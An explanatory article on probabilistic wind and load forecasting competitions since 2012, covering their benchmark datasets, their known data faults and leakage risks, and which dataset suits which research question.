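# Benchmark datasets from probabilistic energy forecasting competitions, and what they have taught about forecast evaluation

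## Probabilistic energy forecasts and the competitions that test them

A probabilistic energy forecast gives a range of possible values, with probabilities, for the electricity that a wind farm, a solar plant or a region will produce or consume at a given time. The more familiar point forecast gives a single value. Grid operators and energy traders use both, most often for the next day. Since 2012, researchers have run open competitions in which teams forecast the output of the same wind farms, or the demand of the same region, and are scored by the same rule. The organisers have usually published the data afterwards, and researchers now use it to compare new forecasting methods with old ones.

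### One wind farm and one day-ahead market

Hornsea 1, a wind farm off the east coast of England, has an installed capacity of 1,200 megawatts (MW), the most its turbines can deliver together. Suppose its owner sells the output in Great Britain's day-ahead market, an auction for the next day's electricity. In the morning, a trader must decide how many megawatt-hours (MWh) to offer for each period of tomorrow without knowing how hard the wind will blow. After the day of delivery, the farm pays the imbalance price for any energy it sold but did not produce, and receives the same price for any surplus.

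In the 2024 competition HEFTCom24, teams traded this farm's output together with the solar power of East England under a simplified form of these rules. *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024* (Browell, van der Meer and colleagues, 2025) sets out the simplified rules. Real companies face the same decision every morning. The French renewable-energy producer Compagnie Nationale du Rhône, for example, had around 50 wind farms with a combined capacity of more than 600 MW and sold their next-day output daily, according to its public data challenge, *Wind Power forecasting for the day-ahead energy market* (2020).

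The trader might receive a single forecast of 540 MW for the hour from 6 to 7 pm. In settled weather, output might be almost certain to fall between 480 and 600 MW. If a storm front is due sometime that evening, the same 540 MW could be the middle of a range from 130 to 1,020 MW, because the front may pass before or after that hour.

The trader should bid differently in the two cases. Suppose electricity sells for £60 per MWh in the auction, a missing MWh costs £100 to buy back, and a surplus MWh earns £50. Each MWh sold but not produced then loses £40, and each MWh produced but not sold in the auction gives up £10. Offering one more MWh raises average revenue as long as the chance of failing to produce it is below 10/(10 + 40), or 20%. The best bid is therefore the level that output has a 20% chance of falling below, which might be 500 MWh in settled weather and 230 MWh with the front on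 its way. A trader who offers 540 MWh on the stormy evening and produces 130 loses £40 on each of the 410 missing MWh, or £16,400 in an hour. Great Britain's actual rule is harder to handle because a single imbalance price applies to both surpluses and shortfalls, and the trader doesn't know it when bidding, so a good bid depends on a view of prices as well as wind.

A grid operator uses the range to decide how much generating capacity to hold in reserve, since it must keep supply equal to demand at every moment even if wind falls short or demand runs high. To cover a drop from 540 MW to the bottom of the range, it needs 60 MW of reserve on the settled evening and 410 MW on the stormy one. Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues (2022), in *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition*, point out that better demand forecasts also cut operating costs by reducing the need for reserves.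 Operators of local networks need ranges because a cable can have a one-in-five chance of exceeding its limit even when the average forecast flow is below it. The Dutch grid is close to its limits, and Reeze, van Es and Schilders (2026), in *Incorporating Weather Uncertainty in Energy Forecasts*, describe work at the network company Alliander on forecasting ranges for the lines at risk of overload.

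In *Cluster-based regime-switching AR for the EEM 2017 Wind Power Forecasting Competition*, a paper on a competition they won, Browell and Gilbert (2017) reported a broad academic consensus that wind forecasts should be probabilistic, but found that many users still worked with single values. Single values are easier to interpret, and building probabilities into a decision procedure takes some effort.

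### How to read nine quantiles

The usual way to write down a range is as a set of quantile forecasts. A quantile forecast is a value that the outcome will fall below with a stated probability, such as 10% or 90%. Here is what the trader might receive for that stormy hour, again with invented numbers:

| Chance that output falls below the value | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
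|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, 6 to 7 pm (MW) | 130 | 230 | 330 | 430 | 540 | 650 | 770 | 890 | 1,020 |

The first column means that the forecaster sees a 10% chance of output below 130 MW, and the last means a 90% chance of output below 1,020 MW. The 50% quantile, or median, is the single number given earlier. Under the invented prices, the trader's best bid is the value in the 20% column.

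A prediction interval is the range between two quantiles. The 10% and 90% quantiles bound the 80% interval, because 80% of the probability lies between them; the 30% and 70% quantiles bound a 40% interval, from 330 to 770 MW. HEFTCom24's teams had to submit nine quantiles for every half-hour of the next day. The official page, IEEE DataPort's *Hybrid Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition*, lists the daily deadline as 9:20 am UTC. Organisers score each quantile with the pinball loss, a penalty that depends on how far the outcome lies from the quantile and on which side.

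Such a table doesn't show how far output could fall below the 10% quantile or how output in one hour relates to output in another. It gives a one-in-ten chance of output below 130 MW, but not whether that means 120 MW or a complete shutdown, which matters to an operator planning for bad days. Adding up the 10% quantiles of 24 hours does not give the 10% quantile for the day, since wind output is rarely that low in every hour at once. Anyone who needs the daily total has to forecast it directly or model the dependence between hours.

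### Where the range comes from

Day-ahead wind forecasts start from numerical weather prediction (NWP), which calculates future weather by computer from physical equations and the current state of the atmosphere. A statistical model trained on the farm's past output then converts the predicted wind into power. The weather forecasts for EEM20, a 2020 competition on Swedish wind power, came from the 06:00 UTC run on the day before the one being forecast, early enough for traders to use them in the European day-ahead auctions.

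Weather services also produce ensemble forecasts, which consist of several NWP runs with slightly different starting conditions or model versions. The more closely the runs agree, the more predictable the weather is. Ensembles are now also made with machine-learned weather models. Collier (2026) notes in *Using Ensemble AI Models to Better Predict Ramping Events* that the European weather centre ECMWF and the American agency NOAA both put such ensembles into operation in 2025.

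Converting each ensemble run into power does not give a full probabilistic forecast, because the ensemble's spread covers only the uncertainty in the weather. The conversion adds more uncertainty, since the same forecast wind speed can go with quite different power output. Browell, Gilbert and colleagues (2020) describe in *Quantile Combination for the EEM20 Wind Power Forecasting Competition* how they took second place using little more than the ensemble's average. They could not get any further benefit from its spread. This did not surprise them, because earlier work had found that in day-ahead forecasts the conversion was a much larger source of uncertainty than the weather. Their evidence is limited because the competition supplied winds at only 10 metres above ground, far below the hub of a modern turbine.

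Installed capacity also complicates the conversion. New wind farms were opening in all four Swedish regions during the period the EEM20 data cover, so the same wind produced more power late in the record than early on. Installed capacity is not always available, either. At Hornsea 1, a fault in the export cable restricted output from 19 January 2024, a month before HEFTCom24's scored period began.

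The other quantity in these competitions is load, the electricity demand of an area, usually measured hourly. Load depends on temperature and on the calendar (hour, weekday, season, holidays), so load forecasters also need weather forecasts.

An ex-ante forecast uses only information available before the event, so its weather inputs are themselves forecasts. An ex-post forecast covers a past period and may use the observed weather. *BigDEAL Challenge 2022* (Hong, 2022) describes a load forecasting competition with an ex-post qualifying match and an ex-ante final. *BigDEAL Challenge 2022 Qualifying Match Results* (2022) explains that contestants in the qualifying match received a US utility's loads for 2002 to 2006 and temperatures for 2002 to 2007. They then forecast the load for every hour of 2007, already knowing the temperature in each hour. In the final, they had day-ahead temperature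 forecasts instead. An ex-post test is a good way to compare load models without the noise of weather forecast errors, but its results overstate the accuracy that someone planning the next day's operations can expect.

### Why results on private data are hard to compare

In *Predicting the magnitude and timing of peak electricity demand*, Donaldson, Browell and Gilbert found nearly 3,000 papers on short-term load forecasting and concluded that inconsistent data, measures and comparison models make it difficult to identify the state of the art. Farrokhabadi and colleagues add that outsiders cannot replicate many load studies because the data or the experimental settings are missing.

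If one group reports an average error of 8% for a wind farm on a Danish plain and another reports 10% for a farm on a Scottish hillside, the second method may still be better, because wind power is harder to forecast in hilly terrain. The groups may also have calculated their percentages differently. Dividing the error by installed capacity gives a much smaller percentage than dividing it by actual output. Another problem is data leakage, the use of information that would not have existed when the forecast was due. This happens, often without the researcher noticing, when a model's inputs are scaled by the farm's highest output over the whole record, including the test months.

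Selective reporting is harder to detect. A researcher who tries 20 versions of a model on the same test months and publishes the best has selected partly for luck. Comparisons also tend to be unfair to rival methods, because an author tunes the new method carefully and runs the others at default settings. Browell and Gilbert put this more charitably, noting that it is difficult to implement several sophisticated methods on one dataset.

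A competition deals with much of this. Everyone gets the same data and the same measure, and someone who wants the method to win enters it. Entrants submit their forecasts before the organisers release the outcomes, so they can't tune their methods on the test period. HEFTCom24 ran live, so the outcomes did not yet exist when teams submitted their forecasts. The organisers could therefore let teams use any outside data they liked.

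This protection weakens, however, once the organisers publish the outcomes, because anyone can then test against them as often as they like. The organiser's note on *GEFCom2014 Load Forecasting Data* (2017) recommends replicating the competition's set-up and comparing results directly with the top entries. This is sound advice, but a later author who beats the 2014 winner had access to outcomes that the winner could not see. The later result is therefore weaker evidence, even if the model has no leakage.

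A ranking also does not show which method is best in general. It compares teams on one area's data over one period, and their results depend on their skill and care as well as their choice of model. Tao Hong, who chairs the best-known series of competitions, has written that load forecasting has no universally best model, and that only many empirical studies can show where a method is superior. Farrokhabadi and colleagues describe competitions as only a partial answer.

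### The competitions since 2012

Hong, a professor at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, leads the Global Energy Forecasting Competition (GEFCom). Other groups have since run their own contests.

- 2012, GEFCom2012. Hong's fellow organisers were Pierre Pinson, Shu Fan and Rob Hyndman. There were two tracks, which Hong, Pinson and Fan (2014) describe in *Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2012*: wind power, and hierarchical load, meaning the load of several zones and of their total. They published everything, including the solutions, to start a common pool of benchmark data.
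- 2014, GEFCom2014. Hamidreza Zareipour and Alberto Troccoli joined the organisers. This was the first of the series to ask for probabilities, in four tracks (load, price, wind and solar). It drew 581 participants from 61 countries, as Hong, Pinson and colleagues (2016) report in *Probabilistic energy forecasting*.
- 2017, GEFCom2017. Hong, Xie and Black (2019), in *Global energy forecasting competition 2017*, list its novelties: a qualifying match, a load hierarchy of more than two levels, permission to use external data, and real-time ex-ante forecasts.
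- 2017, EEM 2017. TU Dresden ran it with the European Energy Market conference, according to University of Strathclyde's *1st Place* (2017). Teams forecast a portfolio of wind farms 2 to 38 hours ahead, every day for two weeks, without any weather forecasts.
- 2020, EEM20. The Swedish university KTH and the company Greenlytics organised it for the same conference. It was new in asking for the output of whole regions, and in supplying weather forecasts on a grid and as ensembles.
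- 2021, the post-COVID demand competition. A committee under Mostafa Farrokhabadi of the company BluWave-ai ran it through IEEE DataPort, an engineering data archive. Its subject was a city's load after the lockdowns had changed consumption, with fresh demand data each day.
- 2022, the BigDEAL Challenge. Hong's laboratory at Charlotte organised it. The final tested the size, timing and shape of each day's peak load.
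- 2024, HEFTCom24. A working group of the IEEE Power & Energy Society ran it, with Jethro Browell in the chair and the energy company Ørsted and the forecasting firm rebase.energy as sponsors. It combined wind with solar, ran live for three months and added a trading track.
- 2025, the WindAI Data Competition. It concerned wind power in Norway's bidding zones. The Norwegian grid operator released the data in February 2026 as Statnett's *WindAI Data Competition 2025* (2026), with weather forecasts and observations from the national meteorological institute.

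Of these competitions, only GEFCom2014, GEFCom2017, EEM20 and HEFTCom24 are known to have asked for probabilistic forecasts of wind or load. EEM 2017, which is easy to confuse with GEFCom2017, asked for single values, as did the competitions of 2012, 2021 and 2022. Hong also announced a GEFCom2021 on solar irradiance (the strength of sunlight) and net load, but it seems never to have produced a dataset.

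The entrants also changed over the years. GEFCom2012 and GEFCom2014 ran on Kaggle and crowdANALYTIX, which are general data-science platforms, and attracted people from outside the energy business. Browell and colleagues concede that HEFTCom24, which ran on the more specialised IEEE DataPort, did not. Almost all its participants worked or studied in the energy sector. More than 170 teams registered, 66 submitted at least once, and 24 finished.

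## Choosing a wind dataset

Three of these competitions left public data for testing probabilistic wind forecasts. GEFCom2014 covers single wind farms in Australia and gave entrants one wind forecast per farm. EEM20 covers four regions of Sweden and gave entrants ten versions of a forecast map. HEFTCom24 covers one very large offshore wind farm and the solar panels of an English region, and gave entrants forecast maps from two weather models. The choice mostly depends on which dataset resembles the problem at hand, but each also has faults that can spoil a result.

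### GEFCom2014: ten farms in Australia

The GEFCom2014 wind files contain the hourly output of ten Australian farms, labelled Zone 1 to Zone 10, for 2012 and 2013. The organisers divided each farm's output by its nominal capacity, as *A Novel Smoothed Loss and Penalty Function for Noncrossing Composite Quantile Estimation* (2019) explains, so a value of 0.45 means 45% of full output. For each hour, the files also include ECMWF forecasts of the west–east and south–north wind components at 10 and 100 metres above the ground. Entrants had to calculate speed and direction from these components. For example, components of 6 and 8 metres per second make a south-westerly wind of 10 metres per second (the square root of 36 + 64).

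The competition had 15 tasks of one month each. For each task, entrants received the month's weather forecasts, but none of its power output, and returned 99 quantiles, from 1% to 99%, for every hour and every farm. The weather forecasts were made one day ahead, so this is a day-ahead problem even though entrants submitted a month at a time. A method that uses the previous day's output has an advantage that no entrant had in 2014, so its score isn't comparable with theirs.

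The organisers published the data with their competition paper. The whole package, which covers all four tracks and a later classroom competition, is 120 MB, according to Hong (2016) in *probabilistic energy forecasting gefcom2014*. *GEFCom2014 Load Forecasting Data* links to a free copy for readers without access to the journal. The wind data are in the file GEFCom2014-W_V2.zip. According to *Task 2.3 Test Cases*, a list of benchmark data from the international research group IEA Wind, the folder for Task 15 contains everything in the 14 earlier folders. Splitting the Task 15 hours at random therefore causes leakage, because the model trains on months that come after the ones being tested. Repeating the competition requires training each task only on the months before it.

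Some published descriptions of the data are wrong. *A Collection and Categorization of Open-Source Wind and Wind Power Datasets* (2022) gives the series' dates as January to September 2012. The fifteen monthly tasks ended in December 2013, so they must have begun in October 2012, and the catalogue probably describes only the training data for the first task. It also lists the farms' locations as "disclosed", which appears to be a slip for "undisclosed". IEA Wind's table repeats the 2012 competition's details in the 2014 row, so it lists seven farms instead of ten.

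The missing locations are the main limitation. *Smooth Pinball Neural Network for Probabilistic Forecasting of Wind Power* (2017) notes that the weather forecasts were for the farms' exact positions, but entrants never received the coordinates. Without them, nobody can add a second weather model, a grid of surrounding points or a description of the terrain, all of which commercial forecasters use. A smaller problem is that power is scaled by each farm's capacity, which is also unknown, so researchers can't add the ten farms up into a portfolio in megawatts, only average them as if they were the same size.

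A second Australian dataset fills some of the gap. It covers 22 farms at known locations in the south-east over the same two years, with output every five minutes from the market operator AEMO. It has no weather forecasts, and researchers first used it to forecast a few minutes to a few hours ahead. *Efficient Deterministic Renewable Energy Forecasting Guided by Multiple-Location Weather Data* (2024) converted it to hourly values and tested day-ahead methods on it alongside GEFCom2014. Some of the same farms may be in both datasets, so good results on both are weaker evidence than they seem. The study also made single-value forecasts for GEFCom2014 using its own split of the data, so its errors don't show how a method would have ranked in the 2014 competition.

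### The older data: GEFCom2012 and EEM 2017

GEFCom2012 offers a longer record. IEA Wind lists seven farms at an unknown location, with hourly output from 2009 to 2012 and ECMWF wind forecasts for 1 to 48 hours ahead. The competition asked for single-value forecasts, so it has no probabilistic leaderboard. Researchers can fit quantiles to these data, but they can compare the results only with methods they run themselves.

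Users should check which version of the GEFCom2012 wind data they have. The copy in the R package tscompdata, *GEFCOM2012 wind power data*, contains only the training data, with gaps for the periods that entrants had to forecast. The supplement to the competition paper by Hong and colleagues includes the solutions. According to a reader's comment on Hong's blog, the power file there is complete but the weather files still have many missing values. These gaps are probably deliberate, because entrants forecast blocks of up to 48 hours, and a weather run issued halfway through a block would have come too late for its first hours. Filling the gaps with later weather runs would make the test easier than the original.

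The EEM 2017 dataset is smaller still. Browell and Gilbert (2017), in *EEM 2017 Wind Power Forecasting Competition*, archived one year of training data, the inputs for the competition period, the organisers' results and their own winning code in R. The training year includes weather data from GFS, the American global weather model, but teams had none for the scored days. The dataset is therefore suitable only for testing how well a model can forecast from a portfolio's recent output, and two weeks of scored days will give only a rough answer.

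### EEM20: four regions of Sweden

The target in EEM20 is the total hourly wind output of each of Sweden's four electricity price regions, from SE1 in the north to SE4 in the south. Entrants started with one year of data and forecast the following year in six two-month tasks, giving nine quantiles from 10% to 90%. After each task the organisers released the actual output, so the training data grew by two months at a time.

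The weather data are much richer than GEFCom2014's. They come from the Norwegian Meteorological Institute, whose forecasts cover Sweden with a grid of 169 by 71 points. *Novel machine learning methods to enhance wind power probabilistic forecasting* (Lacoa Arends, 2020), a master's thesis built around the competition, lists seven variables: temperature, the two wind components, gusts, air pressure, cloud cover and humidity. Each has ten ensemble members, which makes 839,930 numbers for every hour, or about 7.3 billion for the training year.

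Few of these variables are useful for forecasting. Lacoa Arends scored how closely each one was related to regional output on a scale from 0 to 1. Wind speed scored 0.52 to 0.70, gusts scored nearly the same, and wind direction and humidity were close to zero in most regions. Using both speed and gusts made a model slower but no more accurate, presumably because weather models derive gusts largely from wind speed. A newcomer can begin with the two wind components and temperature and ignore the rest.

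Users of the 10-metre wind forecasts need to estimate the wind at turbine height. *Day-ahead Wind Power Predictions at Regional Scales* (Basu, Watson and colleagues, 2020) describes how the third-placed team multiplied the 10-metre speed by (H/10)^α, where H is the turbine's hub height and α depends on the terrain and the state of the atmosphere. The team set α to 0.3 everywhere because many Swedish wind farms stand near forest. At 100 metres, that doubles the wind speed, while an α of 0.2 would raise it by only 58%. Below a turbine's full output, power grows roughly with the cube of wind speed, so an α of 0.3 gives about twice as much power as 0.2. A statistical model can learn the average ratio of hub-height to 10-metre wind speed from past output, but the true ratio changes from hour to hour as the air becomes more or less stable, and the 10-metre wind alone contains little information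 about those changes. GEFCom2014 includes wind forecasts at two heights, so a model can calculate the ratio directly.

The organisers also supplied a register of 4,004 turbines with their position, height, rotor diameter, capacity and installation date. It is needed because capacity grew so fast. By Lacoa Arends's count, 582 turbines with a combined 2.02 GW started up during the two years, 23% of the final 8.64 GW. The growth was very uneven:

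| Region | Capacity at the end (GW) | Added during the two years (GW) | Share added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE1 | 1.33 | 0.78 | 59% |
| SE2 | 3.01 | 0.74 | 25% |
| SE3 | 2.66 | 0.48 | 18% |
| SE4 | 1.64 | 0.03 | 2% |

Capacity more than doubled in SE1 but hardly changed in SE4, so a method that beats its rivals in SE4 is probably better at predicting power from weather. One that beats them only in SE1 may just be better at accounting for new wind farms.

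The register has errors. The organisers warned that it is missing about 4% of capacity, as the Swedish wind power association counted 4,099 turbines and 8,984 MW. Basu and colleagues found hub heights and rotor diameters of 1 metre, 30 turbines with no hub height and 79 with no terrain height. Browell and colleagues, the Strathclyde team that came second, reported that some large farms reached full output later than their listed date, and that correcting this by hand improved their scores considerably. The weather files are also missing three whole days (14 May and 26 September in the first year, 30 July in the second), which the organisers left out of the competition. Lacoa Arends found another 128 hours missing from the first year, so the training data lack about a week in all.

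The dates in the files, 2000 and 2001, can't be correct, although both Delft documents treat them as real. Sweden had only about 0.3 GW of wind power in 2001, but the register lists 8.6 GW. It also includes turbines of up to 4.2 MW, well above the commercial models of that time, and the four price regions did not exist until November 2011. The organisers must have shifted the dates, presumably to stop entrants from looking up the answers, since Sweden's regional wind output is public. The capacity figures suggest the true years are probably 2018 and 2019.

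The months seem to be genuine and the intervals between dates are consistent, so seasonal patterns and the order of events are preserved. But joining the data by date to other records, such as historical weather for 2000 or electricity prices for 2001, would pair every hour with the wrong day. Days of the week are unreliable for the same reason.

The data are available from the University of Strathclyde's archive, where Browell and colleagues deposited them with their code. A smaller archive from Delft University of Technology, *Codes and datasets associated with the paper "Day-ahead Wind Power Predictions"* (2020), holds the Delft team's notebooks and forecasts. At 1.6 MB, it is too small to include the weather grids.

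### HEFTCom24: an offshore farm and a region's solar

The HEFTCom24 portfolio combined the 1.2 GW Hornsea 1 wind farm with about 2.4 GW of solar capacity in East England. The half-hourly training data start on 20 September 2020, more than three years before the scored period, which ran from 20 February to 19 May 2024.

The weather forecasts come from ICON-EU, the German weather service's European model, and from GFS. Both models run four times a day and give hourly values, so users must interpolate to get half-hourly ones. The files contain grids of points around Hornsea 1 and over East England, plus points at British population centres for predicting electricity prices. They are free to download from IEEE DataPort under a Creative Commons licence and total about 760 MB compressed. The page also has a small file of the farm operator's published notices of reductions in available capacity.

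The solar half of the target is an estimate. For wind, Elexon, the company that settles Great Britain's electricity market, publishes the farm's metered output. East England's solar plants are individually too small to appear in Elexon's data, so the organisers used a regional total modelled by Sheffield Solar. A forecaster is therefore partly predicting that model's output. If the model has a consistent error, a statistical method trained on its figures will learn the error and score better for reproducing it.

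Wind and solar are separate in the historical data, so researchers interested only in wind can train and test on Hornsea 1 alone. The entrants' forecasts, however, cover only the combined total. In their paper on the competition, Browell and colleagues therefore scored the hours from 8 pm to 8 am UTC separately, as a stand-in for wind-only production. This split works well in February, but by May the sun rises over East England at about 4 am UTC, so a careful user should use sunrise and sunset times to select the dark hours.

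The cable fault restricted the wind farm's output for much of the scored period. Negative prices also affected output in 37 hours, including seven on 23 March when the farm shut down completely because producing would have cost money. No team predicted the shutdown. A weather-based model will score badly in such hours however well it forecasts the wind, so anyone using the data to study wind forecasting should report results both with and without those hours.

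HEFTCom24 stands out because its organisers published an archive of every team's forecasts and market bids, so a researcher can compare a new method with the winner for each half-hour, not just by final score. Teams could miss up to five days, and the organisers filled those days with forecasts from the benchmark method, which did very badly during the cable fault. Comparisons that use the archive should therefore leave out the filled days.

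### What newer datasets add

The competition datasets all cover few places. Several larger collections have appeared outside competitions since 2025. *Seamless short- to mid-term probabilistic wind power forecasting* (2025) uses the half-hourly output of 73 British wind farms from 2019 to 2023. It removes periods when farms were deliberately held back and estimates the capacity actually available, which addresses problems like those caused by Hornsea 1's cable and EEM20's register. It forecasts from 6 to 168 hours (a week) ahead and pairs the output with ECMWF's high-resolution single forecast and 50-member ensemble. The data are on Zenodo, an open archive.

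The ensemble forecasts come from a public archive that stores only some variables, every six hours, on a half-degree grid, because retrieving years of them at full resolution would have been far too slow. Half a degree is about 55 km from north to south, much wider than most wind farms. The archived ensemble has wind only at 10 metres, while the single forecast also includes 100 metres. Unlike EEM20, the dataset can still be used to test whether ensemble spread becomes useful several days ahead, when the weather is much harder to predict.

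The University of Glasgow's *ECMWF/ENS* (2025), a follow-up release for users of HEFTCom24, extends the ensemble forecasts for Great Britain to the whole of 2024. The 9.8 GB dataset has a grid that includes Hornsea 1 and East England. Researchers could add these forecasts to the competition's data and check whether an ensemble would have improved the entries.

Other recent work covers more of the world, but access to the data is less certain. *UniWind* (2026) tests a day-ahead method at 15-minute steps on 24 wind farms, two in Britain and the rest in the Chinese provinces of Shandong, Shanxi and Anhui. The Chinese farms have weather data from both ECMWF and GFS, while the British ones have only five variables, all from ECMWF. It is worth checking that the Chinese farms' owners allow others to use the data before building a study on those farms. For regional output, the closest successor to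 EEM20 is the data that Norway's grid operator released in 2026 from the WindAI competition.

Simulated datasets are easier to get and much larger. IEA Wind lists one with 126,000 American sites and another with 1,494 European regions. Their power output is calculated from modelled weather using an assumed conversion, so they leave out much of the uncertainty day-ahead forecasters face, such as broken turbines, icing and grid limits on output. They are useful for studying how wind varies between places, but a method will score better on them than on a real farm.

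### Which dataset for which question

| Dataset | Place and target | Period and time step | Weather inputs | Forecast asked for | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEFCom2012 | 7 farms, place unknown | 2009–2012, hourly | ECMWF wind, 1–48 hours ahead | Single values | Blanks in weather files; some copies lack the solutions |
| GEFCom2014 | 10 farms in Australia | 2012–2013, hourly | ECMWF wind at 10 m and 100 m, one point per farm | 99 quantiles, day ahead, 15 one-month tasks | No locations or capacities |
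| EEM 2017 | One portfolio of farms | One training year and two scored weeks | GFS weather, but no forecasts for scored days | Single values, 2–38 hours ahead | Very short test |
| EEM20 | 4 regions of Sweden | Two years, hourly, shifted dates | Grid, 7 variables, 10 ensemble members | 9 quantiles, day ahead, 6 two-month tasks | Wind at 10 m only; imperfect turbine register |
| HEFTCom24 | 1 British offshore farm plus regional solar | September 2020 to May 2024, half-hourly | ICON-EU and GFS grids | 9 quantiles, day ahead, 90 daily submissions | Solar estimated; cable fault; negative prices |
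| 73 British farms | 73 farms | 2019–2023, half-hourly | ECMWF single forecast and 50-member ensemble | No competition; authors forecast 6–168 hours ahead | Coarse ensemble data; no outside entrants |

GEFCom2014 is the sensible first test for a new way of estimating quantiles. It is small enough to run on a laptop, its weather inputs are simple, and many published results are available for comparison. It is a poor choice for methods designed to use weather maps, because it has none. EEM20 and HEFTCom24 both suit those methods, and HEFTCom24 is better if the height at which wind speed is forecast matters.

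EEM20 suits studies of how models cope with a growing fleet, with results for SE1 and SE4 best reported separately. HEFTCom24 suits comparisons with what experienced forecasters submitted under a deadline. Its scored period covers only three months, from late winter to spring, so a second test on the whole of 2023, before the cable fault, is a sensible addition. HEFTCom24 is also the only one of these datasets with the electricity prices needed to work out what a forecast was worth to a trader. For forecasts beyond two days, the 73 British farms are the only choice in the table.

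Scores from different datasets should never be listed in the same column. GEFCom2014 losses are fractions of capacity, EEM20 losses are in megawatts averaged over four regions, and HEFTCom24 losses are in megawatt-hours per half-hour. A HEFTCom24 loss of 20 MWh equals 40 MW, or about 1.1% of the portfolio's capacity, while an EEM20 loss of 40 MW is about 1.9% of an average region's capacity. Even these percentages aren't comparable, because two-thirds of the HEFTCom24 capacity is solar, which is trivial to forecast at night, when it produces nothing. Improvements over the same reference method, run on each dataset, can be compared.

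## Choosing a load dataset

Load data are simpler than wind data, since most public load datasets contain little more than hourly load and temperature. They are also easier to misuse, because the temperatures are nearly always measurements. In GEFCom2014, the wind files contain weather forecasts for the target month, which a method may use freely. The load files instead contain measured temperatures for that month, so a method that uses them relies on information that would not have been available when the forecast was made.

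Only GEFCom2014 and GEFCom2017 required load quantiles. Entrants forecast a whole month, or a whole year in one spin-off, rather than a day ahead.

### Why temperature matters most a month ahead

People heat their homes in cold weather and cool them in hot weather, so load is lowest on mild days. *A gradient boosting approach to the Kaggle load forecasting competition* (Ben Taieb and Hyndman, 2014) reports that, in one American utility's data, heating drives demand when the temperature is below about 15°C and air conditioning drives it above about 20°C. A fairly simple regression on temperature, hour and day of the week models load well. One that Donaldson and colleagues fitted to three years of data matched the daily peaks of those same years with an average error of 3.4%.

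Suppose a small utility's load at 6 pm on a January weekday is 170 MW at 0°C and rises by 4 MW for each degree the temperature drops. A regression given the right temperature is usually within 5 MW. A day-ahead temperature forecast that is 2 degrees off adds 8 MW of error. A month ahead, the forecaster knows only the temperatures of past January evenings. If those ranged from −14°C to 8°C, the load could be anywhere from 138 to 226 MW, and the regression's own 5 MW error hardly matters.

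When future temperatures are unknown, forecasters usually run the load model once with each past year's temperatures and take the quantiles of the results. Ziel and Liu (2016) built a benchmark this way in *Lasso Estimation for GEFCom2014 Probabilistic Electric Load Forecasting*. Ten years of temperatures gave ten possible loads for each hour. All 99 quantiles came from those ten numbers, so the most extreme quantiles depended on a single past year.

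Two entrants' results show how little a temperature forecast helps at this range. Haben and Giasemidis (2016), in *A hybrid model of kernel density estimation and quantile regression*, tried a method based on their own temperature forecasts. It was their most accurate method for the first day of a month, but their worst over whole months until the last few rounds. Ziel (2018), in *Quantile Regression for Qualifying Match of GEFCom2017 Probabilistic Load Forecasting*, used temperature only to steady the estimate of the long-term trend, and came second in the track that allowed any data.

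Day-ahead wind forecasting differs from month-ahead load forecasting because a useful weather forecast exists. The task is to turn that forecast into a range of possible output, allowing for errors in both the weather forecast and the conversion to power. A method that is good at extracting power forecasts from weather maps could do well on EEM20, but it would have no useful weather maps to work from in a month-ahead load task.

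### GEFCom2014-L: one anonymous utility

The load track of GEFCom2014, usually called GEFCom2014-L, has one load series and temperatures from 25 weather stations. Xie's doctoral dissertation, which uses the data, describes them as anonymous, and the stations are identified only by number. The first round provided 69 months of hourly load, from January 2005 to September 2010, and 117 months of hourly temperature, starting in January 2001. The four extra years of temperature are useful even without matching load data, because each is another year of weather to run through the load model.

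In each of the 15 rounds, entrants had to submit 99 quantiles for every hour of the next month, and the organisers then released that month's load and temperature. The first three rounds, covering October to December 2010, were trials. The other twelve covered the months of 2011 and counted towards the final score, with later months weighted more heavily.

The data are in the file GEFCom2014-L_V2.zip, in the same package as the wind data. Hong describes 15 task folders, each with a training file and a file of benchmark forecasts. Each training file contains only the data new to that round, whereas the last wind folder contains everything. Users therefore need to join the training files in order, which makes it easy to stop at the right month. The joined files cover seven years of matching load and temperature data. Li (2020) has posted what appear to be the same files on the open archive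 Mendeley Data.

The supplied benchmark is very weak. It uses the load from the same month of the previous year for all 99 quantiles, so it gives no range. Haben and Giasemidis beat it in all twelve rounds, and by at least 40% in nine of them. A 40% improvement over this benchmark is therefore unremarkable, and the overall winner improved on it by about 51% on the competition's weighted measure.

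A better reference is Tao's Vanilla Benchmark, named after Tao Hong. It is a linear regression of load on calendar variables and the current temperature. The Recency Benchmark adds the temperatures of preceding hours and days. Ziel and Liu ran both on the 2011 months and compared them with the lasso, a regression method that discards unhelpful variables. The average pinball losses were 8.05 for Vanilla, 7.95 for Recency and 7.44 for the lasso.

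This comparison was not quite fair, because Ziel and Liu used the average temperature of stations 3 and 9, which fitted the load best, for the lasso and the average of all 25 stations for the benchmarks. Some of the lasso's 7.6% advantage over Vanilla may come from this choice of stations. The effect may be small, since Haben and Giasemidis tested groups of three and six stations for their day-ahead method and got no consistent improvement, but a fair comparison of methods on these data should still use the same temperature series for all of them.

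Losses also vary widely over the test year. Vanilla's was 11.94 in January and 3.53 in October, so a plain average over the year mostly reflects a few cold or hot months. December 2010 was unusually cold, and most teams scored badly the month after. Haben and Giasemidis suspected that this was because teams had tuned their models on that December. With hindsight, they found that a very simple quantile regression would have beaten every January entry.

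### GEFCom2014-E: the classroom version

In autumn 2015, Hong ran a forecasting competition for a class at Charlotte and let outsiders enter. The data, called GEFCom2014-E for "extended", are in the same package and cover temperature from 2004 to 2014 and load from 2006 to 2014. Sixteen teams took part. Each of the five tasks was to forecast 99 quantiles of load for every hour of the next year, starting with 2010 and ending with 2014. After each task, Hong released the actual load and temperature.

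This dataset is the natural choice for testing year-ahead forecasts, where slow changes in the level of demand begin to matter as well as the weather. Ziel, who finished in the top two, adjusted the forecasts for 2012 and 2013 by hand to allow for such a change. The dataset's five test years also make comparisons less dependent on one unusual year. Ziel and Liu's lasso had an average loss of 54.7 against Vanilla's 64.8, but half of that difference came from 2010, when only six years of past temperatures were available for building Vanilla's range, and the two were level in 2013.

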